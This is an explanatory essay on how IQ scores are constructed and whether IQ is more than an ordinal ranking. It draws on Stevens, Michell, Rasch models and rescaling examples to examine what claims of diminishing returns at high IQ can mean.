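# IQ at the High End: Diminishing Returns and the Limits of an Ordinal Scale

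## How an IQ score is made

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a number that sums up how well a person did on a set of mental tests compared with others of about the same age. Test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. Schools use IQ tests to place children, and researchers use them to study why people differ in income or job performance. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019) note in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* that in many countries, extra support for children with intellectual disabilities goes almost only to those with an IQ below 70, and some courts use the same cutoff to judge whether a defendant is accountable.

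People often claim that extra intelligence brings less and less benefit above an IQ of about 130. Whether this is true, or what it would even mean, depends on what IQ points stand for, which depends on how testers produce them.

### From answers to a number

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS, is the best-known IQ test for adults. Pearson published the fifth edition in 2024 for people aged 16 to 90. Seven short subtests, which take about 45 minutes, give the overall IQ. Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024) shows the results of an invented 70-year-old woman, and her numbers illustrate the whole process.

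On one subtest, Matrix Reasoning, which asks test takers to pick the picture that completes a pattern, she has a raw score of 16. That number means little alone because it depends on how many questions the subtest has and how hard they are. It has to be compared with the results of the norm sample, the group used to set which raw score corresponds to which IQ. Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) reports a norm sample of 2,020 people for this edition. The publisher tested them in 2023 and 2024 and matched them to the census on five demographic traits. The woman's 16 is at the 75th percentile for her age, which means that 75 percent of people her age score the same or lower. Pearson expresses this rank as a "scaled score" of 12, on a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

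Her scaled scores on the seven subtests are 14, 15, 11, 12, 10, 9 and 11, which add up to 82. The same comparison places this total at the 77th percentile for her age, which converts to an IQ of 111.

The last step uses a formula that Macmillan's *A.2 Converting Scores for Purposes of Comparison*, an appendix to a psychology textbook, gives as

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person is above or below the average. When testers start from a rank, they take z from the normal curve, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve of elementary statistics: z is the point on the curve with the right share of the area to its left. For the 77th percentile that point is about 0.74. Fifteen times 0.74 is 11, so the IQ is 111. (Pearson also gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 106 to 116, since the same woman would not get exactly the same total on another day.)

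The same answers can earn different scaled scores depending on the comparison group. The same report also compares the woman with people aged 20 to 34, and against them her raw score of 16 on Matrix Reasoning earns a scaled score of only 9, around the 37th percentile. Her Vocabulary score moves the other way, from 15 among people her age to 16 among the younger group.

An IQ score also depends on when the norm sample was tested. Raw scores in many countries have risen by an average of about three IQ points per decade since the early 20th century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. At that rate, a person whose performance is average today would score about 106 on norms from twenty years ago, so publishers have to keep testing new samples. The way a publisher divides people by age can also change a score. The review *Continuous Norming Approaches* opens with the case of a person who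 gains six IQ points by ageing a month. Such a jump results from using separate norm tables for separate age groups, which can be very inaccurate when the groups are too few or too small. Lenhard and colleagues work on the usual remedy, a statistical model in which raw scores change smoothly with age.

Since the normal curve fixes what share of people are above any given z, every IQ score has a rarity that anyone can calculate:

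| IQ | z | Share of people at or above | About one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 16% | 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 0.003% | 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 0.0000001% | 1 billion |

Each row is 15 points above the last, but each step increases rarity by a larger factor. A score of 130 is about 7 times rarer than 115, 160 is about 43 times rarer than 145, and 190 is about 290 times rarer than 175. The rarities in the lower rows are only calculated. At these rates, a norm sample of 2,020 people would include two or three with an IQ of 145 or more, and most likely nobody at 160.

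### Where the bell curve comes from

The bell shape of IQ scores comes mostly from the way raw scores are converted to IQs, though people sometimes treat it as a fact that psychologists discovered about intelligence.

Morrison, Simone and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure for an online test from Lumos Labs, their employer, in *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment*. In one subtest, people click on the numbers from 1 to 24 in order, and the raw score is the time they take. The researchers ranked these times within five-year age groups, turned each rank into a percentile, and replaced each percentile with the matching point on a normal curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Then they added up each person's eight subtest scores and did the same to the totals. The final scores would be bell-shaped for any group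 and any distribution of original times, because the procedure assigns each range of scores to a fixed share of people, such as 130 or more to the top 2.3 percent and 115 or more to the top 16 percent. The norm sample was 130,140 users of the company's brain-training service, so a score of 100 means average among such users.

Suppose somebody ranks the 1,000 households of a town by wealth and puts the ranks through the same conversion. The richest household gets a "wealth quotient" of about 149 and the second richest about 145, whether a hundred dollars or a hundred million dollars separate them. The quotients form a bell curve, although wealth itself is distributed very differently. Adult heights within one sex also form something close to a bell curve, but that is a real finding, because height is measured in centimetres, a unit that doesn't depend on ranking people.

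Some tests do not use ranks to calculate IQs. In *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for test developers, Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) distinguish between conversions that give the distribution of scores a chosen shape and linear ones, which only shift and stretch the raw scores and so leave the shape unchanged. Morrison and colleagues say that the Wechsler test uses the rank-based procedure. For the 1981 edition, however, Lenhard and colleagues report that the publisher assumed raw scores were normally distributed at each age and calculated IQs from the mean and standard deviation.

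Even when a publisher converts raw scores to IQs linearly, the bell curve largely reflects the choice of questions. An easy test bunches people near the top of its range and a hard one bunches them near the bottom, so a publisher can get a nearly symmetrical curve by choosing questions of suitable difficulty.

Testers usually convert results into norm scores by assuming that traits and abilities are normally distributed in the population, according to the *Norm Score Calculator*, an online tool from the test-development firm Psychometrica. The assumption may well be reasonable, but testers who build scores to fit a bell curve learn nothing about intelligence when they find that shape in the scores.

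### The older method: mental age

The word "quotient" is a leftover from a different calculation. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon published a test that gave each child a mental age. A child who could do what average six-year-olds do, and no more, had a mental age of six. The German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman at Stanford University used the idea in his 1916 American version of the test:

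ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

An eight-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 125. A child's ratio IQ is easy to understand and doesn't depend on a bell curve.

Ratio IQ doesn't work for adults, because test performance stops rising. Timmerman and colleagues point out that raw scores on intelligence tests rise through childhood, peak in early adulthood and then decline. In the data of Morrison and colleagues, the peak came at about age 25. A 50-year-old woman who performs like an average 25-year-old would have a mental age of 25 and a ratio IQ of 50, half that of an average person her age, even though she did better on the test. Someone who outperforms the average at every age has no mental age, because there is no age group to match.

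David Wechsler avoided the problem in his 1939 test by comparing adults with others their own age, and publishers of children's tests eventually did the same. Modern IQs for both children and adults are "deviation" scores like those in the table above, so a ratio IQ of 150 from an old study and a modern IQ of 150 are different quantities.

### General intelligence and the score

Psychologists usually mean something more specific by "intelligence" than doing well on the test. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who got good grades in one school subject tended to get good grades in others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He reasoned that one general ability contributes to every kind of mental task, alongside many narrower abilities that each matter for a few tasks. He called the general ability g. General intelligence, in this sense, is the common factor that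 statisticians infer from the positive correlations among different mental tests.

These correlations are already at work in the 70-year-old's result. Her seven scaled scores average 11.7, which is 0.57 standard deviations above the mean and would correspond to an IQ of about 109. Her IQ is higher than that, at 111, because it is harder to be above average on the whole set than on any one subtest. How much harder depends on how closely the subtests go together. If they had nothing to do with one another, a total of 82 would be a rare feat and would earn an IQ of about 123. If they moved in perfect step, it would earn 109. An IQ of 111 implies an average correlation between subtests of somewhere around 0.5 or 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is a strong tendency, and it leaves plenty of room for people to be good at one thing and mediocre at another. (The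 woman herself scores 124 on the verbal subtests and 97 on those for working memory.)

An IQ score can be a rough estimate of g, or general intelligence. It also reflects the narrower abilities its subtests require, along with luck and the test-taker's state on the day. In the norming study for one children's test, a pupil scored 125 on that test, 110 on a second and 105 on a third. These differences don't mean that she had three levels of general intelligence. The question of whether more intelligence continues to bring benefits at the high end is normally about g or something close to it, but the data are almost always test scores.

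### What the numbers can carry

The standard vocabulary for how strictly numbers represent things comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he classified scales according to which changes to the numbers leave the scale as good as before.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. Mineral hardness is an example. Geologists give corundum a 9 and diamond a 10 because diamond scratches corundum, and talc gets a 1 because everything else on the scale scratches it. The numbers don't measure how much harder diamond is than corundum. Any rescaling that preserves the order is allowed, so one could square all the numbers or move diamond up to 500 without losing information.

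On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is an example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. The only rescalings allowed are multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant (x′ = ax + b, with a > 0). Squaring is not allowed because it would make equal steps unequal. Ratios of temperatures are not meaningful on either scale, since 20 is twice 10 in Celsius but 68 is not twice 50 in Fahrenheit.

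A ratio scale, such as length, adds a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or inches. The only rescaling allowed is multiplication by a positive constant, x′ = ax. Stevens also had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts. Interval and ratio scales together are often called cardinal, in contrast to ordinal.

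The type of scale affects what one can safely calculate. Suppose two people in one group both score 100, and two people in another score 80 and 125. The second group has the higher average, 102.5 against 100. But if the scale is only ordinal, relabeling the 125 as 110 is equally valid because it keeps everyone in the same order, and the second group's average then drops to 95, below the first group's. Stevens thought that, strictly, researchers should not use means and standard deviations on ordinal scales, but he conceded that psychologists who did so often got fruitful results. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the rule.

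IQ is clearly not a ratio scale. The 100 in the formula is a convention, and the SAT, an American college-admission test, originally used 500 + 100z. A person two standard deviations above the average and a person two below it have IQs of 130 and 70, a ratio of 1.9, but the SAT's formula would give them 700 and 300, a ratio of 2.3.

It is harder to say whether IQ is an interval scale. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. A later version of his classification, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists "standard scores", which include IQ, under interval with a question mark. The formula cannot settle the matter because, as Timmerman and colleagues note, a transformation cannot raise the level of measurement. If the raw scores only rank people, spacing the ranks along a normal curve produces evenly spaced numbers but doesn't show that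 the abilities behind them are evenly spaced.

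## Whether IQ is more than a ranking

Going from an IQ of 100 to 110 moves a person past about a quarter of the population, while going from 150 to 160 moves them past only about one person in 2,500. Both steps are ten points only because IQ scoring fits ranks to a normal curve, so their equal size in points doesn't show that they are equal steps in ability.

Binet and Simon, who made the first intelligence test, open *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) with the aim of measuring a child's intellectual capacity. A few pages later, they write that their scale does not, properly speaking, permit measurement. Michell (2012) explains in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* that they were thinking of how people measure a line, by laying a rod along it repeatedly and counting. Nobody can lay one intellectual quality on top of another,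 so the scale provides only "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Terman, who made the American version, underlined that phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

Binet and Simon added that for practical purposes their classification was as good as a measure. That was true for their purpose, because finding the schoolchildren who needed help required only an order. Michell agrees that most practical decisions based on test scores use only the order. A claim about diminishing returns requires more than an order, because it compares the sizes of steps at different points on the scale.

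Even the order depends partly on how testers add up results. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, points out that one person clearly does better than another only by correctly answering everything the other does and something more. Often each person gets some questions right that the other misses. Suppose one person has scaled scores of 14 and 8 on two subtests, and another has 10 and 11. The first person leads 22 to 21, but if the second subtest counted double, the other would lead 32 to 30. An IQ ranks people on one particular total, and an equally sensible total would put some of them in a different order.

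### If intelligence follows a bell curve

Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that IQ points are equally spaced. He reasoned that if intelligence itself is normally distributed, a normally distributed score that ranks people correctly must have equal units.

If true ability follows a normal curve, the people at the 84th and 97.7th percentiles are one and two standard deviations above average in true ability. Their IQs are 115 and 130. The same holds at every other rank, so for everyone

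IQ = 100 + 15 × (ability − average ability) ÷ standard deviation of ability

This relation, like the one between Fahrenheit and Celsius, keeps equal steps equal. The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether intelligence is normally distributed.

Test scores can't show that IQ is more than a ranking, because test publishers scale the scores to fit a bell curve. The usual argument that doesn't rely on scores is that many genes and life events each affect intelligence a little, and many small, independent effects add up to a bell curve. This assumes that the effects add, which they may not. Suppose 100 genes affect intelligence equally, and the average person has the favourable version of 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone with an IQ of 130 then has 60 favourable genes, and someone with an IQ of 160 has 70. If each favourable gene adds a fixed amount of ability,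 the step from 100 to 130 equals the step from 130 to 160. If each one instead raises ability by 10 percent, the person at 130 has 2.6 times the average ability and the person at 160 has 6.7 times the average, so the second step is more than twice as large. Everyone has the same rank in both cases, and therefore the same IQ.

The argument was meant to establish a unit of intelligence, but researchers would already need one to find out whether the effects add or multiply.

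According to the blog post *Experts Weigh In* (2021), Jensen himself wrote in *Bias in Mental Testing* (1980) that the assumption was almost certainly false, as it usually is in other fields. The post says modest departures from normality are not worth worrying about, which is fair for most of the population but not at the top. The table below compares the normal curve with a logistic curve, another symmetrical bell with somewhat fatter tails. Both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

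| Share of people at or above | Score on a normal curve | Score on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 16% | 115 | 114 |
| 2.3% | 130 | 131 |
| 0.13% | 145 | 155 |
| 0.003% | 160 | 186 |

Up to 130, the two columns differ by about a point. Above that they diverge quickly, and the step from the fourth row to the fifth is 15 points on one curve and 31 on the other. A researcher comparing the average scores of two school classes can ignore the difference, but the choice of curve almost entirely determines how far the best person in 32,000 is ahead of the best in 740.

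### Order without quantity

Jensen assumed that intelligence is a quantity and asked only how it is distributed across people. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued since the 1990s that intelligence may not be a quantity.

An attribute has an order if one can arrange its levels in a line. Of any two different levels, one must be above the other and not the reverse, and if a is above b and b is above c, then a must be above c. A quantity has to meet further conditions, which Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, takes from a 1901 paper by the German mathematician Otto Hölder. The central condition is that whenever a is greater than b, some amount c makes up exactly the difference:

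a = b + c

Lengths meet this condition. A five-metre plank is two metres longer than a three-metre plank, and that difference is itself a length. It is the same length whether one adds it to three metres or to three hundred.

Intelligence might have an order without meeting this condition. A maths test might ask pupils to add fractions, solve a quadratic equation and find an integral. A pupil who can do all three is ahead of one who can do only the first two, who is ahead of one who can only add fractions. The lower two pupils differ by some algebra and the upper two by some calculus. It isn't clear that either gap is larger, or that they are equal. Michell borrows a comparison from Immanuel Kant. Humans are a kind of primate, and primates are a kind of mammal, so the three concepts form an order from specific to general. But the difference between humans and other primates can't be compared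 in size with the difference between primates and other mammals, because the two differences are of different kinds.

Michell calls such an attribute a "heterogeneous order". If intelligence is one, IQ has a more serious problem than a badly spaced scale, because there would be no fact about whether the step from 100 to 110 is larger than the step from 150 to 160. Different causal laws might also apply at different levels, so that teaching which helps people at one level would do nothing for people at another.

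A change in kind doesn't always rule out an underlying quantity. Water turns from ice to liquid to steam as it warms, yet temperature is a quantity. Michell's explanation is that the water changes in kind while the differences in temperature do not. But a defender of intelligence testing can similarly argue that what pupils can do changes in kind as they get better at maths, while the ability behind it changes only in amount.

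In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi defends roughly this answer. Michell treats an ability as the collection of things a person can do, while many test theorists treat it as an unobserved cause that makes a person more likely to do them. A collection of different skills is not a quantity, but its cause might be one. Larroulet Philippi adds that under Michell's description, people couldn't even be ranked on many abilities. If maths ability is just the set of problems a pupil can solve, and two pupils can each solve problems the other can't, then they are not equal, but neither ranks above the other.

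Michell's argument therefore shows that an order alone is no evidence of a quantity, though it doesn't prove that intelligence is only ordinal. This is enough to support his other complaint, that psychometrics, the field that builds and studies mental tests, has always assumed that abilities are quantities and has never seriously tested the assumption. He calls the field "pathological" because he thinks it also hides the omission. He puts much of the blame on Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. By that definition, any test with a scoring key measures something, so psychologists need not ask whether there is a quantity to measure.

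### Equal units from right and wrong answers

The main method for obtaining equal units ignores how people compare with a population and looks at how they do on individual questions. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in which every person has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and only the gap between the two affects the chance of a right answer:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

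Here P is the chance that a given person gets a given question right, and ln is the natural logarithm. P ÷ (1 − P) is the odds of a right answer, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3 to 1. In this equation, the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even and the chance is 50 percent. When ability is one unit higher, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the chance is 73 percent.

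If Anna's ability is one unit above Ben's on this scale, her odds of answering correctly are 2.7 times his on every question. Where he has a 50 percent chance, she has 73 percent. On a hard question where he has 10 percent, she has 23 percent, and on an easy one where he has 90 percent, she has 96 percent. The same ratio of odds holds for any two people one unit apart, whether both are weak or both are brilliant. Unlike a difference in IQ, the distance between them doesn't depend on how many other people fall in between.

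Rasch's model is the simplest of the item response models, statistical models that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model can turn out to be wrong. If Anna's odds of answering correctly were 2.7 times Ben's on easy questions and five times his on hard ones, no pair of abilities would fit their answers.

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced a more general test for hidden quantities. Their theory, conjoint measurement, applies when two things together produce a third and an observer can only rank the results. Michell explains the idea with three people, A, B and C, in rising order of ability, who do equivalent tasks at three levels of motivation. Suppose that A at motivation level 2 does exactly as well as B at level 1. Raising motivation from level 1 to level 2 then improves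 performance as much as B's advantage in ability over A. Suppose also that B at level 3 does exactly as well as C at level 2. Raising motivation from level 2 to level 3 then improves performance as much as C's advantage over B. If ability and motivation are quantities whose effects add up, the two increases in motivation together should equal C's advantage over A. Researchers can test this by checking whether A at level 3 does exactly as well as C at level 1.

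Exact ties are rare, so researchers use double cancellation, a version of the test that requires only knowing which of two results is better. The table below gives invented results for three groups of people on three questions.

| Share who answer correctly | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least able group | 18% | 38% | 60% |
| Middle group | 33% | 57% | 77% |
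| Most able group | 48% | 71% | 86% |

The least able group does better on the medium question (38 percent) than the middle group does on the hard one (33 percent), so going from a hard question to a medium one helps more than going from the lowest ability to the middle. Likewise, the middle group does better on the easy question (77 percent) than the most able group does on the medium one (71 percent), so going from medium to easy helps more than going from middle ability to the highest. If the effects of ability and difficulty are additive, going from hard to easy must help more than going from the lowest ability to the highest. The least able group should therefore do better on the easy question than the most able group does on the hard one, and it does (60 percent to 48 percent).

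If those two figures were 45 and 50 instead, every row would still rise from left to right and every column from top to bottom, so the groups and the questions would still have a clear order. But no set of abilities and difficulties, added together, could produce the results.

A single pass is weak evidence. Nine different numbers can be arranged in such a table in 42 ways so that every row and column rises, and 36 of those arrangements pass. A table picked at random from these 42 would therefore pass six times out of seven. Larger tables give more chances to catch a real violation, but also more chances for one to appear by luck. With 100 people in each group, the measured success rate on a question that half of a group can really answer will often fall anywhere between 40 and 60 percent, and errors that large can reverse many of the comparisons the test relies on. Researchers therefore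 need large samples and a way of telling real violations from accidental ones.

Double cancellation is also only the first in an endless series of conditions that a true quantity has to meet. According to Michell, by 2008 researchers had worked out which comparisons to make for only the first two, double and triple cancellation.

### What a good fit proves

*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) defends item response models against Michell. It argues that researchers do test these models and regularly reject them when they don't fit the data. The Rasch model even has the additive structure Michell looks for, while allowing for chance in people's answers. Conjoint measurement in its original form makes no such allowance, so a few careless mistakes can make a real quantity fail its tests.

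Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept that no test of a model examines the assumption that ability is a quantity by itself. A Rasch model also assumes that the questions all draw on a single ability and that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability along a curve of a particular shape. When the model fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong. They don't consider this pathological, because scientists nearly always test several assumptions together.

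They also deny that a real quantity has to pass double cancellation. Some questions might tempt very intelligent people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester wants. Such a question could be harder than another for them but easier for everyone else. The effects of ability and difficulty would then not be additive, even if intelligence were a real quantity.

This defence covers less of IQ testing than it may seem to. The older theory of test scores defines a person's true score as their average over an imagined endless series of repeated tests. Borsboom and Mellenbergh agree with Michell that this theory treats true scores as quantities without testing whether they are. They also regret that psychologists often just sum the answers and call the total a measurement. The overall Wechsler IQ is a ranking of such sums, and a well-fitting Rasch model for the questions in one subtest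 would not turn that ranking into a measurement.

Michell's reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), examines what researchers do when a model fails. None of the six textbooks he checked mentions the possibility that the ability isn't a quantity. The textbook writers suspect instead that the questions draw on more than one ability, or that some questions separate strong from weak test-takers better than others. Test developers also tend to discard questions that fit badly, and after enough of this, a good fit reflects the selection of questions as much as the ability.

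He also argues that these models can fit even when the trait being tested has only an order. In an earlier study, he wrote attitude statements whose meanings had an order but no distances, and people's responses fitted a strict model almost perfectly. Two other researchers got the same result. Item response models that allow for luck are easier to satisfy, so he expects they would fit such data too. This argument extends a finding about attitudes to abilities, but it makes it hard to treat a good fit as proof that ability has more than an order.

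Michell's most interesting argument is that the distances in a Rasch scale depend on errors in people's answers. If people never guessed, slipped or lost concentration, they would get every question up to their level right and every harder question wrong. Their answers would then rank people and questions but contain no information about the distances between them. Michell finds it suspicious that better observation would make the measurement impossible. He compares the case to a planetary system that astronomers see around a star only when haze is in the way.

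IQ tests could provide more than a ranking if people's performance varies by the same amount from one occasion to the next at every level of ability. Testers could then express the gap between two people as a multiple of that variation. The larger the gap, the less often the two would swap places when retested. But the test answers cannot show whether the variation is the same size at every level.

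### Two scales that predict the same answers

The reason is that one can stretch the Rasch scale without changing a single prediction. Replace every ability by A = e^ability and every difficulty by D = e^difficulty, where e is about 2.718. The model becomes

P = A ÷ (A + D)

and the odds of a right answer are now A divided by D. Michell gives a version of this second form and uses it to connect the model with ratios. Add a third person, Cleo, who is one unit above Anna on the original scale:

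| | Ability, original scale | Ability, stretched scale | Chance on an easier question | Chance on a harder question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 27% |
| Anna | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 50% |
| Cleo | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 73% |

On the original scale, Anna is halfway between Ben and Cleo. On the stretched scale, she is 1.7 above Ben and 4.7 below Cleo. Both scales give the same chance of a right answer to any question, so no number of right and wrong answers can favour one scale over the other. Double cancellation can't distinguish them either, since it uses only the order of the figures in a table, which is the same on both scales. Psychologists who prefer the original scale have chosen to subtract difficulty from ability rather than divide ability by difficulty, which is convenient but not required by the data.

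Three wooden cubes with sides of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres have volumes of 1, 8 and 27 cubic centimetres. Both measurements put the cubes in the same order, but the middle cube is exactly halfway between the other two by side and much closer to the smallest by volume. Side and volume are both real quantities with a true zero, and neither is the correct measure of a cube's size. Someone stacking the cubes on a shelf needs to know their sides, while someone making them out of gold needs to know their volumes. How much bigger one cube is than another depends on which quantity is meant.

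The two forms of the Rasch model are like the side length and volume of a cube, except that psychologists don't know what each number stands for. Even if intelligence is a quantity and the model fits perfectly, they would still have to find out which number matters for the question they are asking.

In the physical sciences, researchers settled such questions slowly, by connecting a new quantity to ones they could already measure. Larroulet Philippi gives the example of earthquakes. Early scales graded an earthquake by effects such as a few people feeling it, plaster falling, public panic or cracks opening in the ground. These scales mixed different kinds of effects, much as an ability test mixes different kinds of skill. In 1935 Charles Richter instead based his scale on the largest swing recorded by a particular type of seismometer, corrected for distance. Seismologists could check this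 scale in two ways. Readings from different places should give the same magnitude for the same earthquake, and if one earthquake shakes the instrument ten times as much as another at one distance, it should do so at every other distance.

The Richter scale has the same problem as the cube. Each one-point increase in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion but about 32 times as much energy. This does no harm, because seismologists know what both quantities are and can convert between them.

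The closest parallel in mental testing that Larroulet Philippi mentions is the Lexile programme for reading. Its researchers calculate how difficult a text is from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. They can then test whether a pupil gets the same ability score from easy texts as from hard ones, and whether the ratio between two pupils' odds is the same at every level of difficulty. He doesn't claim that the programme has succeeded in measuring reading ability, and he accepts that work of this kind is rare. Most psychological theories are not precise enough to predict how much harder one question will be than another. In his view, researchers may reasonably hope to measure abilities as quantities one day, but only if they do much more of this work. (Some economists take a different route and choose the unit that best matches later outcomes, such as earnings.)

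### Scores that do have equal units

Some tests report scores with a stronger claim than IQ to having equal units. For each one, it helps to ask what those units measure.

The Woodcock-Johnson, an American set of tests of cognitive ability and school achievement, gives a Rasch-based "W score" along with ordinary scores that compare people of the same age. Its publisher sets 500 at roughly the average performance of a ten-year-old and multiplies the Rasch units by 9.1, so that each ten-point increase triples the odds of a right answer. A child whose W score equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. The chance is 75 percent for a child who scores ten points higher and 90 percent for one who scores twenty points higher.

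This makes W scores useful for tracking growth. An average child has an IQ of 100 at both six and twelve, despite learning an enormous amount in between, and a W score shows the increase. But W points are equal steps in the log-odds of answering certain questions correctly. The publisher could instead print the stretched version, in which a child's score would triple whenever the W score rose by ten, without changing any prediction. The steps from 440 to 450 and from 540 to 550 multiply the odds by the same factor, but the Rasch model doesn't establish whether they are equal amounts of intelligence.

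In 1928 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone tried to find the true zero of intelligence, which would have allowed statements like "twice as intelligent". He put children of different ages on one scale by comparing how many in each age group could answer the same questions, assuming that ability is normally distributed at every age. On this scale, the standard deviation increased with the average from age to age, in roughly a straight line. He extended the line back to the point where the standard deviation would be zero, meaning that children would not differ at all. He took this point as the zero of intelligence and placed it around the time of birth. To use invented numbers, if the average rises from 50 to 65 between two ages while the standard deviation rises from 6 to 8, the standard deviation reaches zero at an average of 5.

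The units on Thurstone's scale are standard deviations of an age group, so they are equal amounts of ability only if ability is normally distributed within each group. He therefore needed Jensen's assumption to hold at every age. The zero is also doubtful, because the members of a group can all have the same amount of something without that amount being zero, just as new coins from a mint all have nearly the same weight.

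Reaction time seems to avoid the limits of an ordinal scale because it is measured in milliseconds. Time is a ratio scale, so 200 milliseconds is half of 400. In a typical experiment, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on, or picks the right button out of several. People with higher IQs tend to be somewhat faster, especially when they have to choose between buttons. Jensen spent much of his later career on such experiments.

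Someone who reacts in half the time does not necessarily have twice the intelligence. Suppose that three people take 400, 300 and 200 milliseconds to respond. Their times are equally spaced, but their speeds are 2.5, 3.3 and 5 responses per second, so the second gap in speed is twice the first. Time and speed both have valid physical units, yet the middle person is halfway between the other two only when we measure time. Reaction time is also far too loosely linked with IQ to stand in for intelligence, since many people with fast reactions have ordinary IQs. To convert milliseconds into amounts of intelligence, psychologists would need to know how much intelligence goes with each millisecond saved, and they could learn that only if they already had a unit of intelligence.

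## What "diminishing returns" means on a scale that only ranks

A farmer who spreads one sack of fertiliser on a field might harvest an extra 10 tonnes of potatoes. A second sack might add 6 tonnes and a third 4. Economists call this diminishing returns, because each sack adds less than the one before. The farmer can check this by counting, since every sack holds the same amount.

The definition for ability is the same. Let f(a) be the average outcome, such as yearly earnings, among people with ability a, and let d be a fixed step in ability. Returns diminish when

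f(a + d) − f(a)

gets smaller as a gets larger. On a graph with ability along the bottom and earnings up the side, the curve keeps rising but becomes flatter, a shape that mathematicians call concave. A straight line means constant returns, and a curve that gets steeper means increasing returns.

The definition works only if d is the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Nobody has shown that for IQ points, so it matters how much of the claim depends on this assumption.

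### How relabelling changes the curve

Suppose people with IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 average 0, 10, 16 and 20 on some outcome. The first 15 IQ points add 10 to the outcome, the next 15 add 6 and the last 15 add 4, so returns diminish.

If IQ is only ordinal, any other four numbers in the same order carry the same information, as Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*. Here are two other sets of labels for the same people with the same outcomes:

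| Labels for the four ability levels | Outcome gained per unit of ability, step by step | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 115, 130, 145 | 0.67, 0.40, 0.27 | Diminishing |
| 0, 10, 16, 20 | 1, 1, 1 | Constant |
| 0, 10, 15, 18 | 1, 1.2, 1.33 | Increasing |

The second row uses the outcomes themselves as labels, which turns the curve into a straight line. The same method straightens any curve that rises at every step. The third row places the upper levels slightly closer together than the second row does, which makes the curve bend upwards.

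Labels can seem natural without showing how much each step is worth, which makes it harder to defend the original labels by calling the others contrived. The economists Bond and Lang (2012) give an example in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*. A test checks three skills, each of which requires the one before it. It seems natural to score pupils 0, 1, 2 or 3 by the number of skills they have, whatever the skills are. If the skills are reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, the last step is arguably the biggest. But they might instead be literacy in English, literacy in Latin and fluent conversation in Latin, and then Bond and Lang would value the first step far above the other two.

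They also relabelled real scores from an American reading test. On the published scale, the gap between the average scores of white and black children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. Bond and Lang searched for order-preserving rescalings that would make this growth as small or as large as possible. On one scale, the gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.06, and on another it grew from 0.12 to 0.64.

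Those two scales divide the children into a few tiers and treat everyone within a tier as nearly equal. Bond and Lang themselves consider them implausible, so they also looked for a smooth rescaling that made the scores as predictable as possible from a vocabulary test the children had taken before age four. This raised the correlation only from 0.32 to 0.35, but it removed the growth in the gap, which fell slightly on the new scale, from 0.24 to 0.19. About 18 percent of the third-graders scored higher than any kindergartner, so the method had little information for rescaling their scores.

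### What rescaling cannot change

Some findings, such as whether more ability helps at all, hold on every scale that keeps people in the same order. If people with an IQ of 130 earn more on average than people with an IQ of 115, they still earn more whatever numbers replace 130 and 115.

A flat stretch also stays flat however the ability levels are numbered, as long as their order is kept. If the four outcomes were 0, 10, 16 and 16, the people at the two highest levels would have equal outcomes whatever numbers stood for their ability. Researchers can therefore use ordinal scores to look for a threshold, a level above which more ability adds nothing.

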